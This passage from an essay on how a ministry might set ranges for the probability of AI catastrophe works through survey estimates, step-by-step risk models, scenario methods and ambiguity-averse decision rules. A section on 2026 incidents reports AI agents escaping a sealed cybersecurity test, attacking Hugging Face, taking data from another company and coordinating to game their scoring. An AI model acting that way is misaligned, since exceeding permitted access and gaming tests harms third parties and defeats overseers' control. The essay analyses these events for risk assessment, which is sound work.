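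The span of expert estimates can also be too narrow, even when it looks wide. Experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so they can all miss the same thing. Adding more opinions doesn't help if they share a source. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Those models learned from text that people wrote, much of it presumably by people with views on AI risk. An official who counted them as 241 further experts would become more confident without having any new evidence.

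The whole range may also need to be higher, because researchers answering the AI Impacts question presumably allow for governments and companies acting to reduce the danger, whereas the ministry's p is the probability if nobody does anything more. Williams's figure is closer to the ministry's assumption because it assumes no regulation, but it is second-hand and one person's opinion.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

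Officials could instead break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Bates, a health economist, did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), using six steps adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The calculation starts from the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of what people can. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, to estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it.

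| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Building systems that do what people want is much harder than building attractive systems that don't | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The system meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
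| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Bates included the third step because the estimate covers only the risk from AI that nobody controls, not from deliberate misuse. Multiplying all six averages gives 18.7 per cent.

Bates thought this product misleading because it hides how much the respondents disagreed. A computer therefore picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. One low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can compensate, because even multiplying by 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged. The risk was below 3 per cent in about half of the runs and 50 per cent or more in about 5 per cent of them. The geometric mean of the runs, an average that very low values pull down strongly, was 1.6 per cent, and the ordinary average was around 15 per cent.

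A ministry that wants to minimise expected loss should use the ordinary average of the candidate probabilities, so the 1.6 per cent figure is the wrong one for its purpose. The choice matters because the ministry would fund D at 1.6 per cent and C, by a wide margin, at 15 per cent. Suppose it thinks the probability is either 0.1 per cent or 19.9 per cent, and finds both equally plausible. The geometric mean is 1.4 per cent, but the expected loss from catastrophe is 1 unit in one case and 199 in the other. The average is 100 units, which is what a 10 per cent probability would give. Bates put less weight on the 1.6 per cent figure than on the spread of the runs. The spread provides the weights on candidate probabilities that the smooth ambiguity model requires, but it would be of little use to a maxmin ministry, since the highest run would set the top of its range.

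The method can produce too narrow a range if the steps are correlated. The simulation drew each step independently, so it could combine one person's optimism about containing AI with another's pessimism about building it safely. That mixing is a mistake if the truth about one step is a good guide to the truth about the next. If two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent, drawing them independently gives products of 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent, which average 25 per cent. If both are always low or both high, the product is 1 or 81 per cent and the average is 41 per cent. Bates conceded that the method breaks down when steps are correlated, and that the model assumes only one AGI. If ten systems each carried an independent 1.6 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.

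Splitting the catastrophe into steps can also produce too wide a range. An official who estimates that each of six steps has a probability between 50 and 100 per cent, and multiplies all the low ends and then all the high ends, gets a range from 1.6 to 100 per cent. This assumes that all six probabilities could credibly be at their low ends together, or all at their high ends. Separately, people who answer surveys about AI risk mostly already think the subject deserves attention, so a range based on their answers may be too high.

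### Writing the scenarios first

Both of these methods assume that somebody has already thought of the ways a catastrophe could happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the worry that nobody has. It divides harmful events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and proposes an institution for moving events out of the last group.

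Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe with a method from terrorism insurance in the United States, where insurers have to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One exercise specifies a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the amount of explosive and radioactive caesium, the wind direction and the time of day. Under their proposal, an agency would write equally specific stories about AI, such as a terrorist who uses a model to make a nerve agent and spreads it in the subway. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. The agency would publish the story and the revised estimates, and then write the next one.

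The expected loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. An event that happens once in 200 years on average and costs 1,000 units has an expected loss of 5 units a year. If an analyst who looks only at past events has a one-in-five chance of hearing about this possibility, they will count 1 of those 5 units on average. In the model that Carpenter and colleagues use, this analyst always underestimates the frequency of catastrophes and also underestimates how uncertain the losses are.

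The range can still be too narrow, because the agency won't imagine every possible event, however many stories it writes. Carpenter and colleagues note that people who have done this work may become overconfident about what is left. The writers may also leave out the ministry's catastrophe altogether if they prefer stories that an underwriter can price, since an attack on a subway is much easier to price than a permanent loss of human control.

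Vivid stories can inflate estimates too. Each added detail makes a story less probable but often more believable to readers. Carpenter and colleagues call one version of the problem "hyperanxiety" and show that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the exercise can lead a regulator to ban something because of a mistaken estimate. They propose keeping the two groups separate, so that the underwriters can read a frightening story and still give it a probability close to zero. This is sensible, but it depends on the underwriters estimating probabilities well without claims data. The model treats their errors as extra variance with an average of zero, so it would not show the effect of errors that all went in one direction.

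This is the only one of the three methods that tries to find possibilities the experts have missed, and it has no published numbers for AI yet. A ministry could use the method's scenarios to check whether a list of steps leaves out some route to disaster, and use expert estimates to check whether the result is very different from what experts expect.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count similar past events, but there is no suitable group of them, which is the situation Knight called uncertainty. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to give a personal judgment,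 which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

They argued that a good forecasting record doesn't help much, because forecasters build their records on questions that resolve often enough to score. It would take hundreds of comparable questions to tell a forecaster who correctly says 0.1 per cent from one who wrongly says 1 per cent, and there will never be that many for human extinction. They also objected on democratic grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better reason than someone else's guess.

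Researchers' answers about AI can depend on how a question is worded. AI Impacts asks them when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when it will be possible to automate every occupation. Portfolio reports that the date by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of this was 2042 for one question and 2098 for the other, a gap AI Impacts could not fully explain. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the framing of the extinction question also pushes estimates up, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the 2023 survey, according to IFLScience, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment more than a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording. When AI Impacts asked instead how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, 38 per cent gave at least 10 per cent to "extremely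 bad" outcomes. The framing seems to matter, but many respondents were concerned under either question.

In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

One reply is that an official who funds D because nobody knows the probability has still acted as if it were below the 3 per cent break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that she may have other reasons for choosing D, such as being able to justify it to the public, and that the invented figures for programme C leave out a great deal of doubt about whether it would work. Both points are fair, but neither is about the probability of catastrophe.

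A more damaging reply is that the objection can lead to the opposite policy from the one its supporters want. If the numbers are very unreliable, the range should be wider, and a wider range usually has a higher top. A ministry following maxmin would then spend more on preventing catastrophe because the forecasts were so poor. To avoid this result, a critic has to argue either that maxmin is the wrong rule or that a probability needs some positive support before it may enter the range. Setting a minimum plausibility for the worst case is a separate problem, and the amount of spending depends mostly on how it is resolved.

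Both sides sometimes use the word "conservative", but it has two meanings here. A conservative *prediction* claims no more than the evidence establishes, so a scientist who has seen no catastrophe will be slow to forecast one. A conservative *decision* leaves room for being wrong about something dangerous. An engineer, for example, estimates as accurately as she can the heaviest load a bridge will carry, then builds it to hold several times as much. If she lowered her estimate because nobody had proved that heavy lorries would use the bridge, her cautious prediction would lead to a reckless design.

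When forecasters raise their estimates to be on the safe side, caution gets counted twice, which Klibanoff and colleagues aim to prevent by separating beliefs from attitudes. Officials should therefore ask forecasters for their most accurate estimates and put any caution into the decision rule, where other people can see it and argue with it.

### What new evidence does to a range

The usual way to update a range is to apply Bayes' rule to every probability in it. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose officials see something that would be three times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as it would be otherwise. They multiply all the odds by three:

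- 0.1 per cent becomes 0.3 per cent.
- 2 per cent becomes 5.8 per cent.
- 10 per cent becomes 25 per cent.

The range has shifted upwards but is no more precise. The odds at the top are still 111 times the odds at the bottom, because everyone agreed about what the evidence meant and multiplied their odds by the same factor. A single piece of evidence won't settle a disagreement like this if both sides interpret it the same way.

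Repeated observation can narrow a range. Walley, the statistician who defended maximality, proposed a rule for events that either happen or don't. If an event has happened k times in n trials, the range for its probability runs from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). With no trials, the range is 0 to 100 per cent. After 3 cases in 10 trials it is 25 to 42 per cent, and after 30 in 100 it is about 29 to 31 per cent.

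The rule gives too wide a range to help with the catastrophe itself. If officials treated each of the last four years as a trial without a catastrophe, the range would be 0 to 33 per cent a year. But they can observe some of the steps towards a catastrophe many times, such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) breaking the limits people set for them. That is a good reason to divide the problem into steps, even if nobody trusts the overall probability calculated from them.

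Evidence can also make a range wider. Statisticians call this *dilation* when it happens whatever the evidence turns out to be. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn. A cautious player puts the chance of heads at exactly 50 per cent and the chance of red between 40 and 60 per cent. The person then tells her only whether the two "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the chance of heads now equals the chance of red, so it lies between 40 and 60 per cent. If they don't match, it equals the chance of black, which lies in the same range, so either answer widens her range for heads.

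### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to game it. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that the agents also took data from a second company, Modal Labs. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

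None of the survey figures above reflects these events, because AI Impacts collected its answers in 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey a month before the attack. The ministry would have to update the range itself, using Bates's steps to identify where it should change.

The incidents are most relevant to the step at which a system gets the power to do damage, since the agents reached real companies' computers from a test that was supposed to be sealed. They are also relevant to how hard it is to build systems that do what people want, because the agents pursued the score in a way their developers had not intended, although a defender of the technology could blame a badly designed test. They provide little evidence about incentives to build AGI, which Bates's respondents already took almost for granted. It is unclear how far the step about deliberate instructions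 applies, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the testers had set them hacking tasks.

The evidence is mixed on how likely damage is to lead to permanent disempowerment. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, which makes it more plausible that AI systems could act together on a large scale. But Hugging Face contained them, using another AI model after safety restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools blocked its analysis.

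We can put a rough limit on how much this should change the total. If the incidents made officials certain of the steps about damage and about building systems that do what people want, Bates's product would rise from 18.7 to about 30 per cent, a factor of 1.6. The same factor would raise the ministry's best guess from 2 to 3.2 per cent, just enough to favour C, and the top of its range from 10 to 16 per cent. The effect could be much larger for someone whose low estimate depended on one of those steps. An expert who said 0.1 per cent because she was sure that agents would stay inside their test environments has lost her main reason for that estimate. The incidents should matter very little to an expert who gave the same estimate because she thinks people could always shut AI down in the end.

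Some people think such incidents make a catastrophe less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters expected that warning events would lead governments to impose protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. There are signs of a response. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. On this view, a catastrophe is more likely if nothing alarming happens early enough to prompt a response.

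If officials can't decide between these two readings, the news widens their range. Suppose their probability of catastrophe was exactly 2 per cent before the incident. On the first reading, an incident like July's had a two-in-three chance of occurring if a catastrophe was coming and a one-in-three chance if it wasn't. On the second reading, those chances are reversed. After the incident, the probability is 3.9 per cent on the first reading and 1 per cent on the second. If there had been no incident, it would have been 1 per cent on the first reading and 3.9 per cent on the second. With or without the incident, the exact 2 per cent becomes a range of 1 to 3.9 per cent.

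The new range affects the decision because it includes the break-even point. At exactly 2 per cent, every rule favours D. After the news, a maxmin ministry funds C, and it would have done the same if July had been quiet. Judged from before the news, that switch raises expected loss by 2 units, so the ministry would have accepted a loss of up to 2 units to avoid finding out. Critics of ranges consider this absurd, since free information shouldn't make a decision-maker worse off by her own standards. A defender can reply that the ministry knows less than it thought about what incidents mean, and that it could avoid the extra loss by fixing its plan in advance and keeping to it.

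Forecasters also disagree about how to read the events, and there is little evidence of how they have reacted. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October, in which 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Neither "meaningful" nor "very plausible" is a probability, so a ministry can't use them to move the ends of its range. Putting the Forecasting Research Institute's question to the same panel again would show whether the experts' estimates have moved, and whether they have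 moved in the same direction.

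## Is it the danger or the remedy that is uncertain?

Raising the top of the ministry's range has helped programme C so far because we assumed that C cuts the probability of catastrophe by exactly a fifth. In practice, officials would rarely know a remedy's effect so precisely. They may be unsure how likely the catastrophe is, how well C would work, or both. Ambiguity aversion favours C when the uncertainty is about the catastrophe, and counts against C when it is about how well C would work.

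In *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) compared two medical decisions. In one, a doctor doesn't know how likely it is that her patient is ill. In the other, she knows he is ill but not how likely the treatment is to work. They found that ambiguity aversion makes her more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous and less inclined when the effect of the treatment is.

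### A doctor with two kinds of doubt

Suppose the doctor scores a patient's health from 0 to 100. The scores are invented, but their order follows the standard model. Treatment helps a patient who is ill, but its side effects do some harm to one who isn't.

| Health score | Patient is healthy | Patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100 | 40 |
| Treatment | 90 | 70 |

If the chance of illness is p, the expected score is 100 − 60p without treatment and 90 − 20p with it, so treatment is better when p is above 25 per cent. The doctor's best guess is 15 per cent, at which not treating scores 91 and treating scores 87. But she thinks anything from 5 to 40 per cent is credible. At 40 per cent, treating scores 82 and not treating scores 76, so a doctor who follows maxmin treats.

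Treatment works here like insurance, because the patient gives up a little health in the good case for protection in the bad one. Across her range, the expected score runs from 97 down to 76 without treatment and from 89 down to 82 with it.

Now suppose the doctor is certain that the patient is ill but unsure whether the treatment will work. His score stays at 40 if she does nothing. Treatment raises it to 70 if it succeeds and lowers it to 10 if it fails, so with a failure rate of f the expected score is 70 − 60f. Treatment is better when f is below 50 per cent. At her best guess of 35 per cent, the expected score with treatment is 49. But if she thinks the failure rate could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, the expected score could be as low as 34. Under maxmin she doesn't treat, because doing nothing gives 40 whatever the failure rate is.

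Berger and colleagues proved their results for the smooth ambiguity model. A companion note, *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, extends them to maxmin, to α-maxmin, and to a rule called contraction expected utility, which Gajdos and colleagues proposed in 2008. Under each of these three rules, the doctor behaves as if she had settled on a single probability, q, and maximised expected utility with it:

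- Maxmin: q = the highest probability
- α-maxmin: q = α × the highest probability + (1 − α) × the lowest
- Contraction expected utility: q = α × the highest probability + (1 − α) × the average

More aversion to ambiguity means a higher α and therefore a higher q. A higher q makes treatment look better if q is the chance of illness, and worse if q is the chance that treatment fails. With the scores above, an α-maxmin doctor treats the patient with the doubtful diagnosis once α is above about 0.57, and refuses the doubtful treatment once α is above 0.75. Contraction expected utility, which is close to Ellsberg's own formula, gives thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 if the average equals the doctor's best guess. E-admissibility and maximality permit either choice in both cases, because both ranges include a break-even point.

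Ordinary risk aversion has the same two effects, according to *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022), because the effect in each case depends on whether treatment narrows or widens the spread of possible results. Ambiguity aversion strengthens these effects, and it does so more when the doctor's range of probabilities is wider.

### A known danger and a doubtful remedy

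The ministry's original problem was like the doubtful diagnosis, and maxmin moved officials from D to C.

Suppose instead that they knew the probability of catastrophe was 4 per cent but were unsure how much C would reduce it. C might cut that probability by anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent, and their best guess is still 20 per cent.

| Expected total loss | C has no effect | C cuts the danger by 20% | C cuts the danger by 40% |
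|---|---|---|---|
| Programme D | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Programme C | 50 | 42 | 34 |

The best guess favours C, with an expected loss of 42 against 44 for D. Maxmin favours D, because C's worst expected loss is 50, while D's is 44 however well C would have worked. The same attitude that earlier led the ministry to choose C over D now leads it to choose D. Under α-maxmin, the ministry switches to D once the pessimism weight exceeds 0.625.

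But switching takes more caution when the remedy is ambiguous than when the danger is, even though the best guess separates the programmes by 2 units in both cases. When only the danger is ambiguous, a ministry using the smooth model switches to C once it raises its expected losses to a power of about 1.22. When only the remedy is ambiguous, and officials give equal weight to no effect and a 40 per cent cut, it switches to D only at a power of about 3.8. Doubt about the danger spreads D's expected loss over 99 units, whereas doubt about the remedy spreads C's over only 16. A moderately cautious ministry could therefore fund C in both cases.

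Officials might also run a trial of C before committing the budget. Suppose a trial costs 1 unit and shows for certain whether C has no effect or cuts the danger by 40 per cent. The ministry then funds C if it works, for a total loss of 35, and D if it doesn't, for a loss of 45. If the two results are equally likely, the expected loss is 40, which is lower than for funding either programme without a trial. A maxmin ministry that counts "C certainly doesn't work" among the credible possibilities turns the trial down, because in that case it would lose 45 with the trial and 44 without it.

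*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* finds the same pattern for doctors who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. When the doctor doubts the treatment, ambiguity aversion makes her more inclined to test instead of treating straight away, but also more inclined to neither test nor treat. When she doubts the diagnosis, it makes her more inclined to test a patient she would otherwise have left alone, but also more inclined to treat without a test. Ambiguity aversion could therefore raise or lower the total number of tests, so for the ministry it is not a general argument for more research before acting.

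### When both are uncertain

An actual ministry would be uncertain about both the danger and the remedy, a case that neither of Berger and colleagues' two models covers. The conditions below are derived from the ministry's invented figures and are not a published result.

Call p, the ministry's probability of catastrophe, the hazard, and write e for the effect of C, meaning the fraction by which it cuts p. The expected losses are:

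D: 4 + 1,000p

C: 10 + 1,000p × (1 − e)

Suppose that any credible value of p can go with any credible value of e. D's worst case is then the highest p, and C's worst case is the highest p together with the lowest e. Setting one against the other, the terms for the danger itself cancel, and maxmin favours C when

highest hazard × lowest effect × 1,000 > 6.

D saves 6 for certain. If the highest hazard is 10 per cent, officials must be confident that C cuts the danger by more than 6 per cent.

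| Lowest credible effect of C | Worst expected loss with D | Worst expected loss with C | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the danger by 5% | 104 | 115 | D |
| None | 104 | 110 | D |
| Cuts it by 5% | 104 | 105 | D |
| Cuts it by 10% | 104 | 100 | C |
| Cuts it by 20% | 104 | 90 | C |

We can also ask whether ambiguity aversion improves C's position at all, compared with simply using best guesses. At the best guesses of 2 and 20 per cent, C saves 4 units. Maxmin credits it with the highest hazard times the lowest effect, times 1,000. So ambiguity aversion helps C when

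highest hazard × lowest effect > best-guess hazard × best-guess effect.

Here that means a lowest effect above 4 per cent. If the lowest effect is 5 per cent, C is worth 5 units under maxmin, which is more than under the best guess but still less than the 6 that D saves. The worst-case hazard is five times the best guess, so C gains as long as its worst-case effect is more than a fifth of its best-guess effect. Whether C gains therefore depends on whether the hazard or the effect is more uncertain in proportion to its best guess.

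If officials can't rule out that C does nothing, the highest hazard stops mattering. D comes out 6 units ahead whether the top of the range is 10 per cent or 50 per cent, so effort spent defending that number is wasted. If the lowest effect is as small as 1 per cent, a maxmin ministry funds C only if the top of the range is above 60 per cent. An advocate of catastrophe work who relies on maxmin has more to gain from showing that some measure reliably has a small effect than from arguing that the danger might be enormous.

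A possible backfire would lead the ministry to refuse C under maxmin, even if the money had no other use. A safety technique might, for instance, make a system look trustworthy enough that companies release it sooner. If C could raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 per cent of its value, its worst expected loss would be 115, compared with 110 from funding neither programme. A higher hazard widens this gap, because a backfire raises the probability in proportion to its starting value.

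This is hard to accept as a general policy, because one can imagine almost any measure backfiring. Under D, for example, less fraud might lead people to trust AI systems more and give them more control. If that raised a 10 per cent hazard to 10.6 per cent, it would cancel everything D saves. Officials who count a speculative backfire against one programme but not the other have decided between them before applying any rule.

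The smooth model is much less sensitive to the possibility that the remedy is useless or harmful, because it also gives weight to the good possibilities. With the earlier two camps of experts and squared losses, D was equivalent to a known loss of about 45.8, and C to one of 40.6 when it cut the danger by exactly a fifth. If C is equally likely to do nothing or to cut the danger by 40 per cent, its equivalent loss rises only to about 41.5. If C is equally likely to raise the danger by 20 per cent or cut it by 60 per cent, its equivalent loss is about 44.2, and the ministry still funds it. Maxmin would reject C in both cases.

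α-maxmin gives yet another result. With a hazard from 0.1 to 10 per cent and an effect from nothing to 40 per cent, the ministry funds D whatever its α, if it applies the same α to both programmes. Its pessimistic side sees a useless remedy, and its optimistic side sees a danger so small that there is hardly anything to prevent. Neither gives any weight to a large danger that C would cut, which is the case for funding C.

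The analysis so far assumed that the hazard and the effect vary independently. Whether they do depends on why the hazard might be high. Catastrophe may be likely because companies skip cheap precautions, in which case a programme that enforces them would do the most good where the danger is greatest. If a 10 per cent hazard always comes with a 30 per cent effect, C's worst expected loss is 80 and maxmin favours it, even if C would do nothing if the hazard were 0.1 per cent. Or catastrophe may be likely because nobody knows how to control very capable systems. If a 10 per cent hazard comes with an effect of only 3 per cent, C's worst expected loss is 107 and maxmin favours D. Two people who agree on both ranges can therefore still disagree about which option ambiguity aversion favours.

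### Insurance with an uncertain payout

Buchak's conclusion seems to favour documented harms. A *steady increase programme*, such as handing out mosquito nets against malaria, almost certainly does a small amount of good. *Existential insurance* slightly lowers the probability of a massively bad event, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. An *existential lottery ticket*, such as Buchak's example of a programme to colonise Mars, slightly raises the probability of a massively good event.

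In the worked example, the bad event is worth −100, the good event 100, and any other outcome 0. The insurance takes one percentage point off the probability of the bad event, the lottery ticket adds one point to the probability of the good event, and the steady programme adds just over 1 unit if neither event happens. All three add 1 unit of expected value, so someone who maximises expected utility doesn't mind which she funds.

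People who dislike risk give extra weight to worse outcomes, so they rank the insurance first and the lottery ticket last. Ambiguity aversion changes this order. If the insurance might take anything from zero to two points off the probability of the bad event, with a midpoint of one, a person with a pessimism weight of 0.75 values it at only half a unit and prefers the steady programme. She marks the lottery ticket down just as much if its effect is equally uncertain. A donor who dislikes both risk and ambiguity could prefer either the insurance or the steady programme, depending on which dislike is stronger.

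Buchak remarks that, when the averages are equal, only ambiguity aversion can make the steady programme better than both others. That may explain why people who distrust speculative projects often appeal to unknown odds. But in this comparison only the donation's effect is ambiguous, and the probability of the bad event is exact, as when a doctor knows the patient is ill but doubts the treatment.

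If we move the ambiguity from the remedy to the danger, the preference reverses. Suppose the bad event has a probability somewhere between 1 and 9 per cent, and the insurance reliably cuts it by a fifth. At the midpoint of 5 per cent the cut is again one percentage point, so the insurance is still worth 1 unit on average. The person with a pessimism weight of 0.75 treats the probability as 7 per cent and values the cut at 1.4 units. She prefers the insurance to the steady programme, although her attitude to ambiguity has not changed.

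Buchak also describes reducing the uncertainty about an effect by dividing the money between programmes that can't both fail. Suppose the ministry can't tell which of two theories about the source of the danger is right. Each theory suggests its own remedy, which would cut the danger by 40 per cent if the theory is right and do nothing otherwise. Spending the whole budget on one remedy could achieve nothing, so a maxmin ministry prefers D. If half the money buys half the effect, splitting the budget gives a 20 per cent cut whichever theory is right. At a known hazard of 4 per cent, the split has an expected loss of 42 against D's 44, so the ministry funds the split.

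This depends on exactly one of the theories being right. If both could be wrong, the lowest effect is zero again, and splitting gains nothing under maxmin. Buchak shows more generally that an ambiguity-averse donor has a reason to diversify only when the credible probabilities of success can't both be at their lowest at once.

### Unnecessary work and insufficient work

The philosopher Mogensen, in *Long-termism for risk averse altruists*, asked whether altruists who avoid risk should be more or less willing to work on the far future. For ambiguity, it helps to separate the two ways work to prevent extinction can make no difference. It can be unnecessary, because humanity would have survived anyway, or insufficient, because the catastrophe happens despite it.

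Suppose a good long-term future is worth 100 units, and an altruist can either work to prevent a catastrophe or spend her time on a project that is certain to do 1 unit of good now. The table shows one extreme case in which prevention is sure to work but may not be needed, and another in which it is sure to be needed but may not work.

| | Sure to work, and needed | Sure to work, but not needed | Sure to be needed, and works | Sure to be needed, but fails |
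|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term project | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Prevention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An altruist who follows maxmin and has no idea of the odds chooses prevention if it is sure to work, because it guarantees her 100, while the near-term project could leave her with 1. If prevention is sure to be needed but might fail, she chooses the near-term project, because it guarantees her 1, while prevention could leave her with nothing. In the medical model, the first case corresponds to knowing that the treatment works, and the second to knowing that the patient is ill.

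Someone who accepts a single probability for each possibility can ignore whether the danger or the remedy is uncertain. Prevention leaves her 99 units ahead of the near-term project if it averts a catastrophe, and 1 unit behind otherwise. She should choose prevention if the chance that it averts a catastrophe is above 1 per cent, however the remaining probability is divided between prevention being unnecessary and being insufficient.

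An altruist who follows maxmin instead considers the lowest credible chance of a good future, with and without her help. If that chance is 90 per cent without her help and 92 per cent with it, prevention is worth at least 92 and the near-term project at least 91, so she chooses prevention. If her help raises the chance only to 90.5 per cent, she chooses the near-term project.

Ambiguity aversion would count against work on extinction if prevention were sure to be needed but might not be enough. That case assumes that catastrophe is certain without the altruist's help, which hardly anyone believes about AI. One could still argue that it is the more realistic of the two cases, since we can be confident that a dangerous technology needs safeguards but not that any particular safeguard will be enough. But for a ministry that puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.1 and 10 per cent, C would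 most likely be unnecessary. It might also be insufficient, so neither extreme case can settle the ministry's decision, which has to rest on a comparison of the two ranges.

### Reducing a loss or reducing its probability

Economists who study insurance distinguish two ways of dealing with a possible loss. *Self-insurance* makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler does in a fire. *Self-protection* makes the loss less likely, as safer wiring does. Programme C is self-protection, because it lowers the probability of catastrophe. A self-insurance programme might build food reserves or water systems that keep working if AI systems fail.

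Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that people who are more averse to ambiguity spend more on both. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found the same for self-insurance, at least when the ambiguity concerns a single bad outcome, but that ambiguity aversion may reduce spending on self-protection.

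The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about prevention. In Snow's model, effort cuts the probability of the loss by the same *proportion* in every scenario, so it removes more percentage points when the danger is greater. In the main case that Alary and colleagues consider, effort removes the same number of percentage points in every scenario. It therefore does no more good in the bad scenarios than in the good ones, and does not protect an ambiguity-averse person against having underestimated the danger.

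So far, Programme C has followed Snow's assumption by cutting the probability by a fifth. Suppose it instead cut the probability by 0.4 percentage points, which is a fifth of the best guess of 2 per cent. It would then save 4 units whether the probability was 1 per cent or 10 per cent. D would save 6 throughout that range, so the ministry would choose D under every rule. Ambiguity aversion made the ministry switch to C only because C did more good when the danger was greater.

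A programme that reduces the damage always saves more in more dangerous worlds. If it lowers the damage from 1,000 units to 800 and leaves the probability p unchanged, it saves 200p units, exactly as C does. A measure that reduces the probability saves more in those worlds only if it removes more percentage points there, and officials need a reason to believe that it does. Alary and colleagues show that the case for prevention is weaker still if effort removes fewer points when the danger is greater, because spending then makes the person's position more ambiguous.

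In the model of Alary and colleagues, an ambiguity-averse person may even pay less for a fixed cut in the probability than someone who is neutral towards ambiguity. They explain that prevention costs money, and money matters more to people who have suffered a loss. Suppose a household has $100,000, would lose half of it in a fire, and cares equally about a given percentage change in its wealth however rich it is. Ambiguity aversion makes it act as if a fire were more likely, say 40 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

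| The household acts as if the chance of fire is | It will pay, for each extra dollar it would have after a fire | It will pay, for each percentage point off the chance of fire |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33 cents | $578 |
| 40% | 57 cents | $495 |

The household will pay more for self-insurance, because it now thinks it is more likely to need the extra dollar. Cutting the chance of fire by one percentage point does as much good as before, since it still means one chance in a hundred of keeping $50,000. But the household now thinks it is more likely to end up poor, when it would miss the money spent on prevention more, so it will pay less for prevention.

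*The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) reports a similar split in an experiment. Participants became more likely to buy insurance when the probability of a loss rose in an ambiguous way. When they couldn't buy insurance, they invested more in precaution if they knew the probability than if it was ambiguous.

The household's reason for paying less depends on when it pays. In the model of Alary and colleagues, the cost of prevention reduces the household's wealth at the same time as the fire does. Berger (2014) studied people who make the effort one period before they learn whether the loss happens, and found that ambiguity aversion then raises effort as long as effort doesn't increase the ambiguity, which Berger considers the usual situation. A government that funds AI safety research years before any catastrophe is closer to Berger's model, because it pays out of a budget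 that the catastrophe hasn't yet damaged.

The household's reason doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to need the money. Treating extinction as more likely therefore lowers the expected cost of spending it. A ministry that mainly fears a catastrophe with survivors can't use this argument, since the survivors might badly need the money it spent.

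## Setting a range for what AI safety measures achieve

The ministry invented its figure for programme C's effect, a one-fifth cut in the probability of catastrophe, just as it invented the range for the danger. Evidence about the effect is harder to find, because nobody can count the catastrophes a measure has prevented. Researchers can only observe intermediate results, such as how a model behaves in tests, how often incidents occur, or whether a company follows its own rules. Doctors also use intermediate results when they check that a drug lowers blood pressure before they know whether it prevents strokes, but they can eventually count how many patients have strokes.

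A maxmin ministry cares most about the low end of the range, because a remedy that might do nothing loses to programme D however large the danger. Officials therefore need to know what researchers have and haven't measured, and whether a remedy could make things worse.

### Training against deception

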